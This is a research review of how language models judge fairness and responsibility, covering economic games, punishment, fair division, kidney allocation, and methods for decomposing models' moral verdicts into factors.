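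Suppose the proposer keeps 8 out of 10 and offers 2. Accepting is worth 2 − 6α to the responder. Rejecting is worth 0, because it leaves both players with nothing, so the responder should reject if α is above one third. For the proposer, this division is worth 8 − 6β and an equal split is worth 5. A proposer with β above 0.5 would therefore prefer the equal split, even if the responder were certain to accept 2.

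Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model from Google. Gemma played both roles with pools of 2 to 10, and each set-up was repeated 100 times. As responder, it accepted almost any positive offer. Its estimated α was 0.454, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 in typical human experiments, and its estimated β was 0.542, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for people. These estimates imply a stronger aversion to having more than the other player than to having less, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

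The estimate of α is rough. A responder with an α of 0.454 should refuse an offer of 1 out of 10, because 1 − 8 × 0.454 is well below zero, yet Gemma accepted nearly every offer. Accepting the smallest possible offer only sets an upper limit on α, which is 1 for a pool of 3 and 0.125 for a pool of 10. Gemma's α may therefore be lower than the estimate, which would make the reversal larger.

The estimate of β has a different problem, because Corazzini and colleagues based it on ultimatum offers. Someone may offer half out of guilt, or because they expect the responder to reject anything less. A dictator game would separate the two motives, since the recipient can't refuse. In versions of the ultimatum game that gave the players genders, Gemma offered 46% to 48% on average, which either motive could explain.

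Gemma is not necessarily typical. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the same formula to earlier models, and one of them, Llama 2 13B, rejected every offer, which made its α enormous.

Mood also affects how models respond to offers. Tak and colleagues put models in a sad or disgusted mood before showing them unfair offers, and most models then rejected more of them, as people do in some experiments. The researchers note that the ultimatum game is widely studied, so the models may have learned this effect from descriptions of it.

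### Paying to punish someone else's unfairness

A responder who rejects a low offer might be angry at their own bad treatment. Third-party punishment removes that motive, because the punisher has lost nothing. In the largest test of third-party punishment on models, *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 1,159 Chinese adults.

In each round, two players have earned 30 points together and one of them decides how to divide the points. The split is 15:15, 16:14, 17:13, 18:12, 19:11 or 20:10, with any larger share going to the divider. An observer with 10 points of their own can accept the division or pay that round's price, from 0 to 9 points, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero without changing the other player's. The six splits and ten prices make 60 rounds, each with a new pair of players. The observer reports how pleasant and how intense their feelings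 are after seeing the split and again after deciding.

The main study had 1,017 human observers. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek V3 and two models that write out their reasoning before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Each model played 1,017 simulated people, each with the age, gender and personality scores of a real participant.

All four models punished more often than people. Their odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of accepting) were about 12 times people's for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models' rate of punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high up to 20:10. The models seem to follow a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment, whereas people seem to consider how unequal it is.

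The price of punishment influenced the models less than it influenced people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. People responded to the price although a point was worth only a hundredth of a yuan. A model can't spend points, so the price is just another number in its instructions. We may therefore learn little from its weak response about how a model would trade fairness against a loss that mattered for its task.

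#### Fairness, cost and emotion

To estimate what influenced each decision, Liu and colleagues trained a separate program to predict it from the split, the price and the two emotion ratings. They then calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each piece of information changed a prediction, by comparing predictions with and without it across all combinations of the other pieces.

For people, the split accounted for 34% of the total influence, the price for 31%, the pleasantness of the feelings for 21% and their intensity for 14%. The split was also the largest influence for GPT-3.5 (54%) and DeepSeek V3 (37%). Pleasantness was the largest for o3-mini (43%) and DeepSeek R1 (41%). The price accounted for 11% to 28% in the four models.

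In the next table, a positive number means the factor promoted punishment, and a negative number means it discouraged punishment.

| | Emotion | Price |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | +0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.08 | +0.14 |

The two reasoning models responded to the price most like people did, but emotion had about three times as much influence on their decisions as on people's. Liu and colleagues conclude that models give emotion more weight than cost.

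That conclusion depends on treating emotion and fairness as separate influences, but they overlap. Observers report their feelings after they see the split, and those feelings are largely a response to it. If a model reports displeasure at every unequal split and pleasure at every equal one, its emotion rating is equivalent to a label for whether the split was equal. The prediction program can then use either, and the SHAP values may attribute fairness's influence to emotion. The finding that price has a weak influence is safer, because the researchers set the price at random.

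People punished more when they were asked about their feelings than when they did the task without those questions. The increase was larger in every model except o3-mini, where it was about the same as in people. People also punished more after rating their emotions than after solving a sum on the same kind of grid, so having to report numbers does not fully explain the effect in people.

For the models, a simpler explanation than emotion is that the rating stays in the conversation. A model that has reported strong displeasure has that rating in its input when it chooses whether to punish, and punishing is the choice consistent with it. Armstrong's experiments showed the same kind of carry-over with no emotion involved.

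#### Do other studies find the same?

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and 54 people on almost the same 60-round task. DeepSeek V3 again punished most unequal splits, whatever the price of punishing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also behaved as if they had a threshold, accepting fair splits and reliably punishing unfair ones. Llama 3 8B punished often, and the size of the inequality and the price had little effect on its choices. Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished.

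The results for GPT-3.5 are hard to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues found that people punished about as often as the GPT models on average, while in the larger study GPT-3.5 punished far more often than people. The two studies used different descriptions of the simulated people, and an average from 54 participants who vary a lot is imprecise. The studies share two authors, so their agreement on DeepSeek V3 is not fully independent evidence.

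Descriptions of the simulated people can greatly affect the results. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), model agents without individual personas punished unfairness 100% of the time, even at a temperature of 1, and their behaviour varied only when they were given personas. The agents also decided how much money to entrust to an observer who had or hadn't punished. Once instructed to reason about their partner, they trusted punishers more, as people do, but the effect was a little over half as large as in people.

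Punishment can encourage cooperation as well as express disapproval. In group games where each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, people generally contribute more when players can pay to punish each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested eleven models in such a game, and the median model bought punishment in 97% of runs. But last-round contributions fell in four of the nine models that the researchers could compare, and they tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. These results suggest that some models have learned that people punish unfairness without learning when punishment helps.

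### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave models and 150 people the same problems and asked about their own share, whereas a punisher judges what someone else received. In each problem, four people, usually pirates, divide ten objects, and the participant puts a dollar value on each object. In one problem, the treasure is worth $236 to the participant, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73.

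Economists have several standards for such a division. It is *proportional* if everyone gets at least a quarter of the total by their own valuation. A quarter of $236 is $59, so $73 is enough. It is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's share to their own, which is harder to satisfy. If another pirate had the stone bust, the diamond and the radio, worth $101 to the participant, the trophy and the jacket would still be a proportional share, but the participant would envy that pirate. Because objects can't be cut up, often no division meets these standards, so economists have defined weaker versions. One requires only that removing a single object from the other person's share would end the envy.

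People and models ranked the standards in much the same order, with envy-free divisions at the top. The models were usually stricter than people about the other standards. The table shows how often participants called their share acceptable when it was proportional or met one of two weaker standards.

| | Saw only their own share | Saw all four shares |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek 70B | 77% | 73% |
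| Phi-4 14B | 36% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33% | 19% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 33% | 14% |

The three strongest reasoning models are at the bottom of the table, and they expressed less satisfaction when shown that someone else had a share preferable to their own. More capable models did not match people more closely. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, gave the same answer as its matched human participant 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people also agree with each other.

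Some participants were instead asked whether they would like to keep their share or swap it for another pirate's. Han and colleagues counted keeping a share as judging it fair. On this measure, people judged 31% of shares fair, compared with 73% when asked whether the share was acceptable. But someone can think a share is fair and still prefer a better one, so the swap question probably measures ambition as well as fairness. The models' written reasoning fits this interpretation. When the choice was whether to swap, the reasoning was mostly about the model's own gain, whereas when models saw only their own share and judged whether it was acceptable, the reasoning mostly compared it with a quarter of the total.

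The swaps are more useful as evidence of selfishness. When participants knew how much the others valued each share, all the models took a swap that benefited both sides in over 80% of the cases where one was available, while people did so in fewer than half. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. These people may have been generous, but they could also have made mistakes, since someone who misreads the values would both miss good swaps and accept bad ones.

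A strict attitude to one's own share seems to conflict with Gemma 7B's readiness to accept almost any ultimatum offer, but rejecting an offer costs the responder money, while calling a share unacceptable costs nothing. The models also differ in age and size. A researcher would have to give the same model both tasks to find out whether strict judgements lead to costly refusals.

Models seem to have different priorities from people when dividing goods among others. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), people tended to choose *equitable* divisions, in which each recipient places the same value on their own share. One problem had only one equitable division. It was people's most common answer, at 32.6%, but GPT-4o chose it once in 100 replies and the other models never did. The models preferred efficient divisions, even when the researchers increased the resulting inequality.

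### Choosing who gets a kidney

Dividing treasure has low stakes and gives everyone something, whereas a donated kidney can go to only one patient. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, to choose between two patients. People had faced the same choices in earlier studies.

The first set had 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, and sometimes in more than one of these. Like most people, most models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice. In the eight models for which the researchers report the figure, 0.2% to 6.2% of answers went against the model's own usual choice.

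A second set showed how the models combined several features. There were eight patient profiles, made by crossing three features:

- age 30 or 70
- one drink a month or five a day
- healthy or with skin cancer in remission

Each of 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs of patient profiles. All the models agreed with people about the best two and worst two profiles, but many put drinking ahead of age, while people generally did the opposite. Some models based every choice on one feature. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People were more willing to trade one feature against another, and could prefer an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and was also ill.

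A test that changed one feature at a time would miss this difference. A model might favour younger patients and lighter drinkers, as people do, and still choose differently from them when the younger patient is the heavier drinker.

Dickerson and colleagues also let models and people flip a coin instead of choosing. People flipped the coin fairly often in all kinds of cases, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often of the models, but still much less often than people. Offering other ways to avoid a choice, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference. According to Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin because they don't want to accept agency for the result. If so, the human answers partly reflect a wish to avoid responsibility, and a model that matched them would have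 to imitate that wish or avoid choosing for some other reason.

Training on human decisions helped only partly. The researchers trained four open-weight models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from the same people. Qwen 3 14B improved most, from predicting 58% of decisions correctly to 77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did slightly better, at 78%. The trained models also learned to flip the coin, but usually not when people did. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

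### From responsibility to treatment

In their later kidney stories, Hosseini and colleagues made the two patients identical except that one had a harmful habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking. They tested twelve models, seven of them with written reasoning both on and off, for 19 configurations. The questions moved from the habit to the disease and then to the treatment.

| Question | People | Models |
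|---|---|---|
| Is the patient responsible for the habit? (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Responsible for the disease? (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Responsible for being denied the kidney? (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Is it unfair to decide by the habit? (1–7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Share giving the kidney to the other patient | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |

The last two rows come from a separate set of stories, in which the patient had always given up the habit. The models judged the patient about as responsible as people did, but rarely used that judgement to decide who got the kidney. Hosseini and colleagues call this the judgement–consequence gap. The models usually chose at random and described deciding by the habit as unfair.

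The models seem to connect the two questions, even though their answers differ from people's. The researchers examined the reasoning or explanations of five configurations in 450 trials. In 279 of these, the model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, and in 97% of those cases the text acknowledged the responsibility and gave fairness as a reason to set it aside. The researchers sorted the texts by keyword search, so the 97% figure is approximate, and written reasons may not be the real cause of a decision. Models also chose at random more often with written reasoning on (88% of the time) than with it off (81.5%), so more deliberation did not bring them closer to people.

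Some models behaved differently, which an average across models does not show. Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the habit and never chose at random, and GPT-5.4 mini gave it to the patient *with* the habit about 20% of the time.

Models' ratings also depended more than people's on whether the patient could have known about the risk. The models' average rating for fault was 3.82 out of 7 when the patient knew and 1.45 when the patient had no easy way of finding out. No average rating from people varied by more than 0.61 points across the same versions. The models rated a patient who had been misled, by a person or by an AI, much like one who had no information.

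This result is surprising because Cushman found that an actor's belief was the strongest influence on blame. The models resembled Cushman's participants more than the people who read the kidney stories did. Those people may have blamed the patient for taking a general health risk, since a patient who doesn't know about kidney failure may still know that smoking and heavy drinking are unhealthy. The models may have focused on the specific risk in the story.

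#### Why did the models choose at random this time?

Models rarely flip a coin in one kidney study but nearly always choose at random in the other. The wording of the option explains little of this difference. Hosseini and colleagues tried several wordings with five models, which chose "decide randomly" in 79% of trials and "flip a coin" in 74%. They suggest that the patients in the earlier study differed in ways people commonly consider relevant, such as age and health, while those in the later study differed only in their culpability.

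That can't be the whole explanation, because some of the earlier choices were between patients who differed only in how much they drank, and the models favoured the lighter drinker. A more likely reason is that heavier drinking suggested the patient would benefit less from the kidney. In the later stories, the patient has stopped drinking, is unlikely to relapse and has the same life expectancy as the other patient. The earlier choices gave no such assurance, so that inference was reasonable.

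Another result from Hosseini and colleagues also supports this. They included stories about hip replacements, where smoking doesn't cause the disease but makes infection after surgery more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 without written reasoning gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85% of these trials, although it had chosen at random every time in the kidney and lung cancer stories. Most other models changed little. The two kidney studies also used mostly different models, so the best test would give the same models both sets of stories, with and without the sentence about equal prospects.

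### What could the proposer have done instead?

None of these experiments separates a dislike of unequal outcomes from a dislike of the intentions behind them. Falk and colleagues separated the two in people by fixing the offer at 8/2 and changing the proposer's alternative. Responders rejected the 8/2 offer far more often when the proposer could have offered an even split. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated this experiment with language models.

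The usual instructions for models leave out the proposer's alternatives. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the responder learns only how many of 100 tokens the proposer has decided to offer. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) ask for the smallest offer the model would accept. A reader will assume the proposer could have offered any amount, so every low offer is both unequal and deliberately selfish.

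Fitting the Fehr–Schmidt formula can't show whether a model's responses depend on the proposer's alternatives, because the formula contains only the amounts each player receives. It assigns accepting the 8/2 offer a value of 2 − 6α, whatever else the proposer could have done.

The punishment studies have the same limitation. The observer sees someone take 16 points out of 30, presumably when 15 was possible. A model that punishes this may object to any inequality, or to people who favour themselves when they could have been fair. Nobody is identified as dividing the pirates' treasure, so participants have no divider's intentions to judge. In the stories about responsibility for being denied a kidney, the reason for the decision is always the patient's habit. Niszczota and Antoniou came closer by keeping the offer the same and changing the proposer from a person to a language model, but they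 asked people, not models, for their judgements.

A researcher could easily test models on the missing comparison by giving a model each of Falk and colleagues' four games in separate conversations and asking, as a check, whether the proposer could have offered more. A model that gives nearly identical answers every time might reject 8/2 in all four games, and then the test could not show whether intention matters. The researcher should therefore vary the offer and find the lowest one that the model accepts in each game. If that amount is lower when the proposer had no fairer option, the model is taking the proposer's options into account.

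The punishment task needs only one extra line, saying that the divider had to choose between 16:14 and 20:10. A model that punishes every unequal split would still punish a divider who chose 16:14, even though that was the fairer option. In the kidney stories, the same patient could receive the organ in every version, whether because of a lottery, the other patient's smoking or the doctor's friendship with the family. Any change in the model's judgement of the doctor would then have to come from how and why the doctor decided.

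## How can a model's verdict be broken down into named factors?

When a model calls an act unfair, a user may want to know which considerations led to that verdict. To find out, some researchers score the text itself on factors such as responsibility and harm. Others estimate how much each feature of a story shifts a model's answers, or mark the model's written reasoning against a list of points a good argument should cover. These methods respectively describe a text's associations, a pattern of verdicts and a written argument, and an accurate account of one can be wrong about the others.

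### Scoring a sentence with a fairness vector

In *Using Word Embeddings Based on Psychological Studies of Fairness* (2021; journal version 2022), Izzidien and Stillwell wanted software that could classify a short sentence about people as fair or unfair and show which factors determined the classification. They took these factors from psychology experiments rather than from a philosophical definition of fairness.

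Izzidien and Stillwell drew their main evidence from dictator games, where the recipient can't retaliate, so a gift is unlikely to be a tactic. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis pooled 25 years of these experiments. Apart from age, the factors that most increased giving were the recipient's need and legitimacy, meaning a rightful claim to the money. They traced both factors to responsibility, because people have a responsibility to respect others' rights and to help those who rely on them.

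Izzidien and Stillwell also cite experiments that varied responsibility directly. In one, players were about three times as likely to give when they were solely responsible for a recipient as when other players might share the responsibility. In another, players who could hand the decision to an agent gave much less. The two researchers then added four factors that they think a judgement of responsibility depends on: benefit or harm to the recipient, benefit or harm to the public, the joy or pain involved, and any reward or punishment that follows.

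These experiments measure what makes people give, which is not quite the same as what makes them call something fair. A player may give out of pity to someone with no claim to the money, or keep it all while knowing this is unfair. Dictator games also contain no accidents, since the dictator always chooses the division. That may be why none of the five factors represents intention, which matters a lot in Cushman's stories.

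Izzidien and Stillwell wrote a pair of opposed sentences for each factor:

| Factor | Positive end | Negative end |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | it was very responsible | it was very irresponsible |
| Emotion | it was joyous | it was sad |
| Public benefit | it was beneficial to society | it was not beneficial to society |
| Personal benefit | it was beneficial | it was harmful |
| Consequences | was free to and rewarded | was sent to prison and punished |

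They turned the sentences into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts. A program learns to produce these lists from large amounts of writing, and texts that people use in similar contexts get similar numbers. The program here was the Universal Sentence Encoder, which represents any sentence as 512 numbers. The procedure then has four steps:

1. For each pair, subtract the numbers for the negative sentence from those for the positive one. The result is a direction, such as the direction from harmful to beneficial.
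2. Add the five directions together to get the fairness vector, v.
3. Encode the test sentence, for example "the boy hit the baby", as a vector s.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of v and s, and call the sentence fair if it is positive and unfair if it is negative.

cosine similarity = (v · s) / (|v| × |s|)

To compute v · s, we multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. |v| and |s| are the lengths of the vectors. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

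Because v is a sum, the score splits exactly into five parts:

v · s = v₁ · s + v₂ · s + v₃ · s + v₄ · s + v₅ · s

A user can therefore see how much each factor contributed to a sentence's score. But a longer direction contributes more, and its length depends on how the encoder represents the two sentences that define it. Izzidien and Stillwell added "very" to the responsibility pair to emphasise that factor. So the weights come from the encoder and the wording, not from estimates of how much people care about each factor.

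#### How well did it work?

Izzidien and Stillwell describe their test list as 200 sentences, but the counts in their results table add up to 190 (100 fair and 90 unfair). The fairness vector classified 74 of the fair sentences and 81 of the unfair ones correctly, for an F1 score of 81.0. A simpler vector, "it was fair" minus "it was unfair", classified 45 fair and 72 unfair sentences correctly, for an F1 score of 55.2. The simpler vector also rated "The man sickened the lady" as more unfair than "The father murdered the boy". The word "fair" has several meanings, which probably blurs its embedding.

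Izzidien and Stillwell also kept the five similarities separate and trained a classifier on them, which raised the F1 score to 86.2. They report a test split of 1:7. If that means they held out about one sentence in seven or eight, they tested the classifier on fewer than 30 sentences, and one or two of those could account for the improvement.

The fairness vector's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with those of a standard sentiment program, which rates how positive or negative language is, so the two overlap but are not the same. The sentiment program rated "The jury convicted the innocent" as positive, presumably because "innocent" is a pleasant word, while the fairness vector rated it as unfair.

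It is less clear whether the vector detects fairness. The sentences labelled fair include "The groom serenaded the bride" and "The nurse snuggled the baby", and most of the unfair ones describe violence. A program that could only tell kindness from cruelty would do well on this list. The labels were also assigned by hand, not averaged from the ratings of a group of readers, so the scores measure agreement with whoever labelled the sentences.

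The vector can't distinguish an accident from an attack. "Jenny burned her partner" gets the same score whatever Jenny meant to do. Adding "accidentally" would change the score only through the word's associations, and people often use that word to describe injuries. The responsibility pair doesn't help much, because "it was very responsible" suggests that someone was sensible rather than that they were responsible for what happened.

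Embeddings can also mishandle negation. The encoder gave "responsible" and "not responsible" a similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.65 for "responsible" and "irresponsible", although "not responsible" and "irresponsible" mean nearly the same thing. A 2023 extension of the method used embeddings from GPT-3.5. Newer embeddings may handle negation better, but they can't add a factor that the sentence pairs leave out.

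### Estimating how much each feature shifts the verdict

A researcher can avoid these problems by starting from verdicts. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In 144 of them, the question is whether someone or something caused an outcome. In the other 62, from four papers, it is whether a harmful act was morally permissible. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story. Each story has labels for features that earlier researchers had found to influence people's judgements, such as whether the harm was avoidable.

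Nie and colleagues measured a feature's influence by its average marginal component effect, which is the average answer with the feature minus the average answer without it.

Suppose these are the shares of people who call an act permissible in four imaginary stories:

| | Harm is a side effect | Harm is a means |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is inevitable | 80% | 60% |
| Harm is avoidable | 40% | 20% |

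The two stories with inevitable harm average 70% and the two with avoidable harm average 30%, so inevitability has a weight of 40 percentage points. The two in which the harm is a side effect average 60% and the two in which it is a means average 40%, so harm being a side effect has a weight of 20 points.

Nie and colleagues compared such weights for people and for models available in 2023 or earlier. The table shows the results for the moral stories, alongside the tendency earlier research had found in people.

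| Feature | People's usual tendency | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Means or side effect | More accepting of side effects | No model showed a clear preference |
| Avoidable or inevitable | More accepting of inevitable harm | ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 leaned this way much more than other models |
| Personal force, such as pushing someone | Less accepting of it | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people |
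| Who benefits | More accepting if the actor also benefits | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 leaned the other way |
| Where the actor intervenes | Prefer acting on the source of the danger to acting on a potential victim | GPT-4 seemed to lean this way, but not clearly |

Larger models generally agreed with people more in aggregate, but their factor weights did not steadily approach people's. Like people, two small models were more accepting of acts that also benefited the actor, but several larger models were not. Nie and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences explains this difference, because people often look after themselves but want others to be altruistic. They add that we may prefer an altruistic model anyway.

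People tend to pick out someone who broke a rule as the cause of a bad outcome, but in the causal stories, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 leaned more towards events that were merely unusual.

#### What could distort the weights?

The way a model answers can change its factor weights even if it always sides with the majority. In the imaginary stories above, a model that always gave the majority answer would say yes to both stories with inevitable harm and no to the other two. Inevitability would have a weight of 100 points and side effects a weight of zero.

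This matters because Nie and colleagues recorded only one answer per story from the chat models and treated it as certain, having first asked about a few stories ten times and always received the same reply. A chat model could therefore show no preference for side effects and still agree with most people. For other models, they read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Those models showed no clear preference either, so the recording method is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

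Some models may have failed to identify whether the harm in a story was a means or a side effect. In a separate test on passages from the stories, text-davinci-002 classified the harm correctly 58% of the time. Always choosing the more common label would have been right 62.5% of the time.

The mix of stories can also distort the weights. In an experiment like Cushman's, every combination of features appears equally often, but a collection of published stories may be unbalanced. Suppose the collection contained three stories like the 80% one, three like the 20% one, and one of each other kind. The weight of inevitability would rise from 40 to 50 points and that of side effects from 20 to 40, even though nobody's judgement had changed.

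Nie and colleagues argue that stories from many papers should mix the features roughly at random, but they acknowledge that their selection may have biased the estimates. The argument is weaker for the moral stories, which come from only four papers. Comparing people and models on the same stories reduces the problem, but a model whose judgements depended only on inevitability would still appear to be influenced by side effects in the unbalanced collection.

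The moral stories also don't separate belief, desire and outcome, the central features of Cushman's experiment. Nie and colleagues recorded whether the actor knew what they were doing for the causal stories but not the moral ones, and none of the moral features contrasts a harmful ending with a harmless one. The closest moral feature is whether the harm is a means or a side effect, since someone who uses harm as a means intends it. Researchers could apply the same calculation to stories that vary belief, desire and outcome, ideally with every combination equally common and many replies per story.

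### Do the factors add up?

Factor weights are averages over many stories, so a researcher who adds them up to explain a single verdict has to assume that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. This is true in the imaginary table, where making the harm inevitable adds 40 points whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

In human judgements, the weight of one factor can depend on the others. In Falk and Fischbacher's formula for fairness, intention makes a large difference to an 8/2 split and none to an even one, so an average weight for intention would be wrong for both. Cushman similarly found that belief mattered more to blame when the actor had caused the harm.

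In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models add up the good and bad things a person has done. They asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which of two people was morally better. In the first stage, each person had done one thing from a list of 229 acts. In the second, each had done two.

The researchers used the models' choices to give every act an Elo rating, as used in chess. Each act starts at 1,000 points and gains points when a model prefers it to another act, gaining more if the other act is highly rated. The researchers rated 160 pairs of acts in the same way and checked whether a pair's rating could be predicted from the ratings of its two acts. The models made 29,134 choices in all.

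The sum of the two ratings predicted the ratings of pairs fairly well. It explained 73% of their variation on average, ranging from 56% for MiniMax M2.5 to 80% for two other models. Chance accounts for only some of the rest, because different models tended to depart from the sum on the same pairs.

The departures were clearest for extreme acts. Zhang and colleagues compared people who had combined an extreme virtue (such as rescuing a stranger from a fire despite severe burns) and a minor wrong (such as punching a friend in an argument) with people who had two minor virtues (such as returning a lost wallet). The two groups had almost the same summed rating, at 2,119 and 2,120 points, but all ten models rated the first group higher, by an average of 35 points. On the usual Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons, so the effect is consistent but modest.

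Twenty-five people answered ten of the same comparisons. When one person's acts were much better than the other's, the participants agreed with the models 91% of the time. On five comparisons that set an extreme virtue and a minor wrong against two minor virtues, they agreed only 62% of the time, and the uncertainty range included 50%. The models all favoured the same side in these cases.

These results support adding as a rough approximation but give a reason to distrust it for extreme cases. They can't distinguish adding from averaging, because every person in the second stage had done exactly two things, and the average of two ratings is half their sum. A third, mildly good act would distinguish the two, since it would raise the total but lower the average for someone who had done two very good things.

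Treating the features of one act like separate acts is also only an analogy. Returning a wallet and punching a friend are separate events, whereas an act's intention and outcome belong to the same event, and one can change what the other means. For example, a burn is a mishap if Jenny didn't expect it and an assault if she did. I expect features of a single act to add up less neatly than separate acts do, but no published study appears to have tested this directly on current models.

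### Marking the written argument

Factor weights also leave out the reasons a model gives. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence published between 2020 and mid-2025. All but one assessed verdicts, while 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning. The paper argues that the emphasis on verdicts is wrong, because reasonable people often disagree about hard moral questions and there may be no correct verdict.

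In *MoReBench*, the largest attempt to assess reasoning, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write marking criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios, a person asks for advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has made. In others, an AI system has to act. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

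Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. An expert gave every criterion a weight, from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically harmful one, and a second expert reviewed the list. The score is the share of the total weight that an argument earns:

score = 100 × (weight of good points included + weight of bad points avoided) / total weight

Suppose a scenario had only three criteria, with weights of +3, +2 and −3. An argument that made the first point, missed the second and avoided the third would score 100 × (3 + 3) / 8 = 75. With MoReBench's actual mix of weights, even an empty answer would score about 10, because it avoids every bad point.

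A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an argument meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human experts on 7,176 cases. Its F1 score was about 76 on its worst group of answers. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much. Any single decision by GPT-oss-120b is therefore not very reliable, but averages over thousands of decisions should be steadier if its mistakes don't favour particular models.

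#### What did the models miss?

The main results come from 14 models' *thinking traces*, the text a model produces before its final answer. The table shows what share of the criteria the traces satisfied.

| What the criteria test | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
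| Logical weighing of considerations | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Helpful guidance | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

The models did worst at explaining how competing considerations relate to each other. In one scenario about AI chess tutors, GPT-5 mini connected students' reliance on the tutor with the risk that they would play worse in an upcoming tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The models' scores on MoReBench were almost unrelated to their scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

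A model can give a good answer even if its trace scores low. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied only 32% of the criteria for helpful guidance, partly because in one case its trace merely noted that it should give a balanced analysis with practical solutions, which it could still have given in its answer. For closed models, the available trace is usually a summary that may leave out points from the real one.

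Length also affects scores, because a longer text has more chances to meet a criterion. In three of the five model families where Chiu and colleagues compared sizes, the smallest model scored highest. After they adjusted for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five.

The method has a clear advantage over matching verdicts because its criteria evidently don't reward one conclusion over another. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios, and the two sets earned nearly the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55.

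#### Marking five skills separately

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, used human judges instead of fixed criteria. They asked six models and a group of people to identify the morally relevant features of a story, say how important each was, explain why it mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information they would need. Nearly 600 people without special training then compared pairs of responses on each of these five skills.

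On twelve published stories, every model did at least as well as people on all five skills. Using a statistical model, Kilov and colleagues estimated that judges would prefer GPT-4o's list of relevant features to a person's about 58% of the time.

They then used twelve new stories that avoided morally loaded words and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Three models now did worse than people at identifying the relevant features. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41% of comparisons with people. The models did no worse than people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

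Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary test stories mention only what matters, which leaves the model much less to work out for itself. That seems plausible, but the second set of stories was also new, so the models could not have seen them in training. Testing models on each story with and without the irrelevant details would separate the effect of those details from the effect of novelty. Newer models have replaced all six and may do better.

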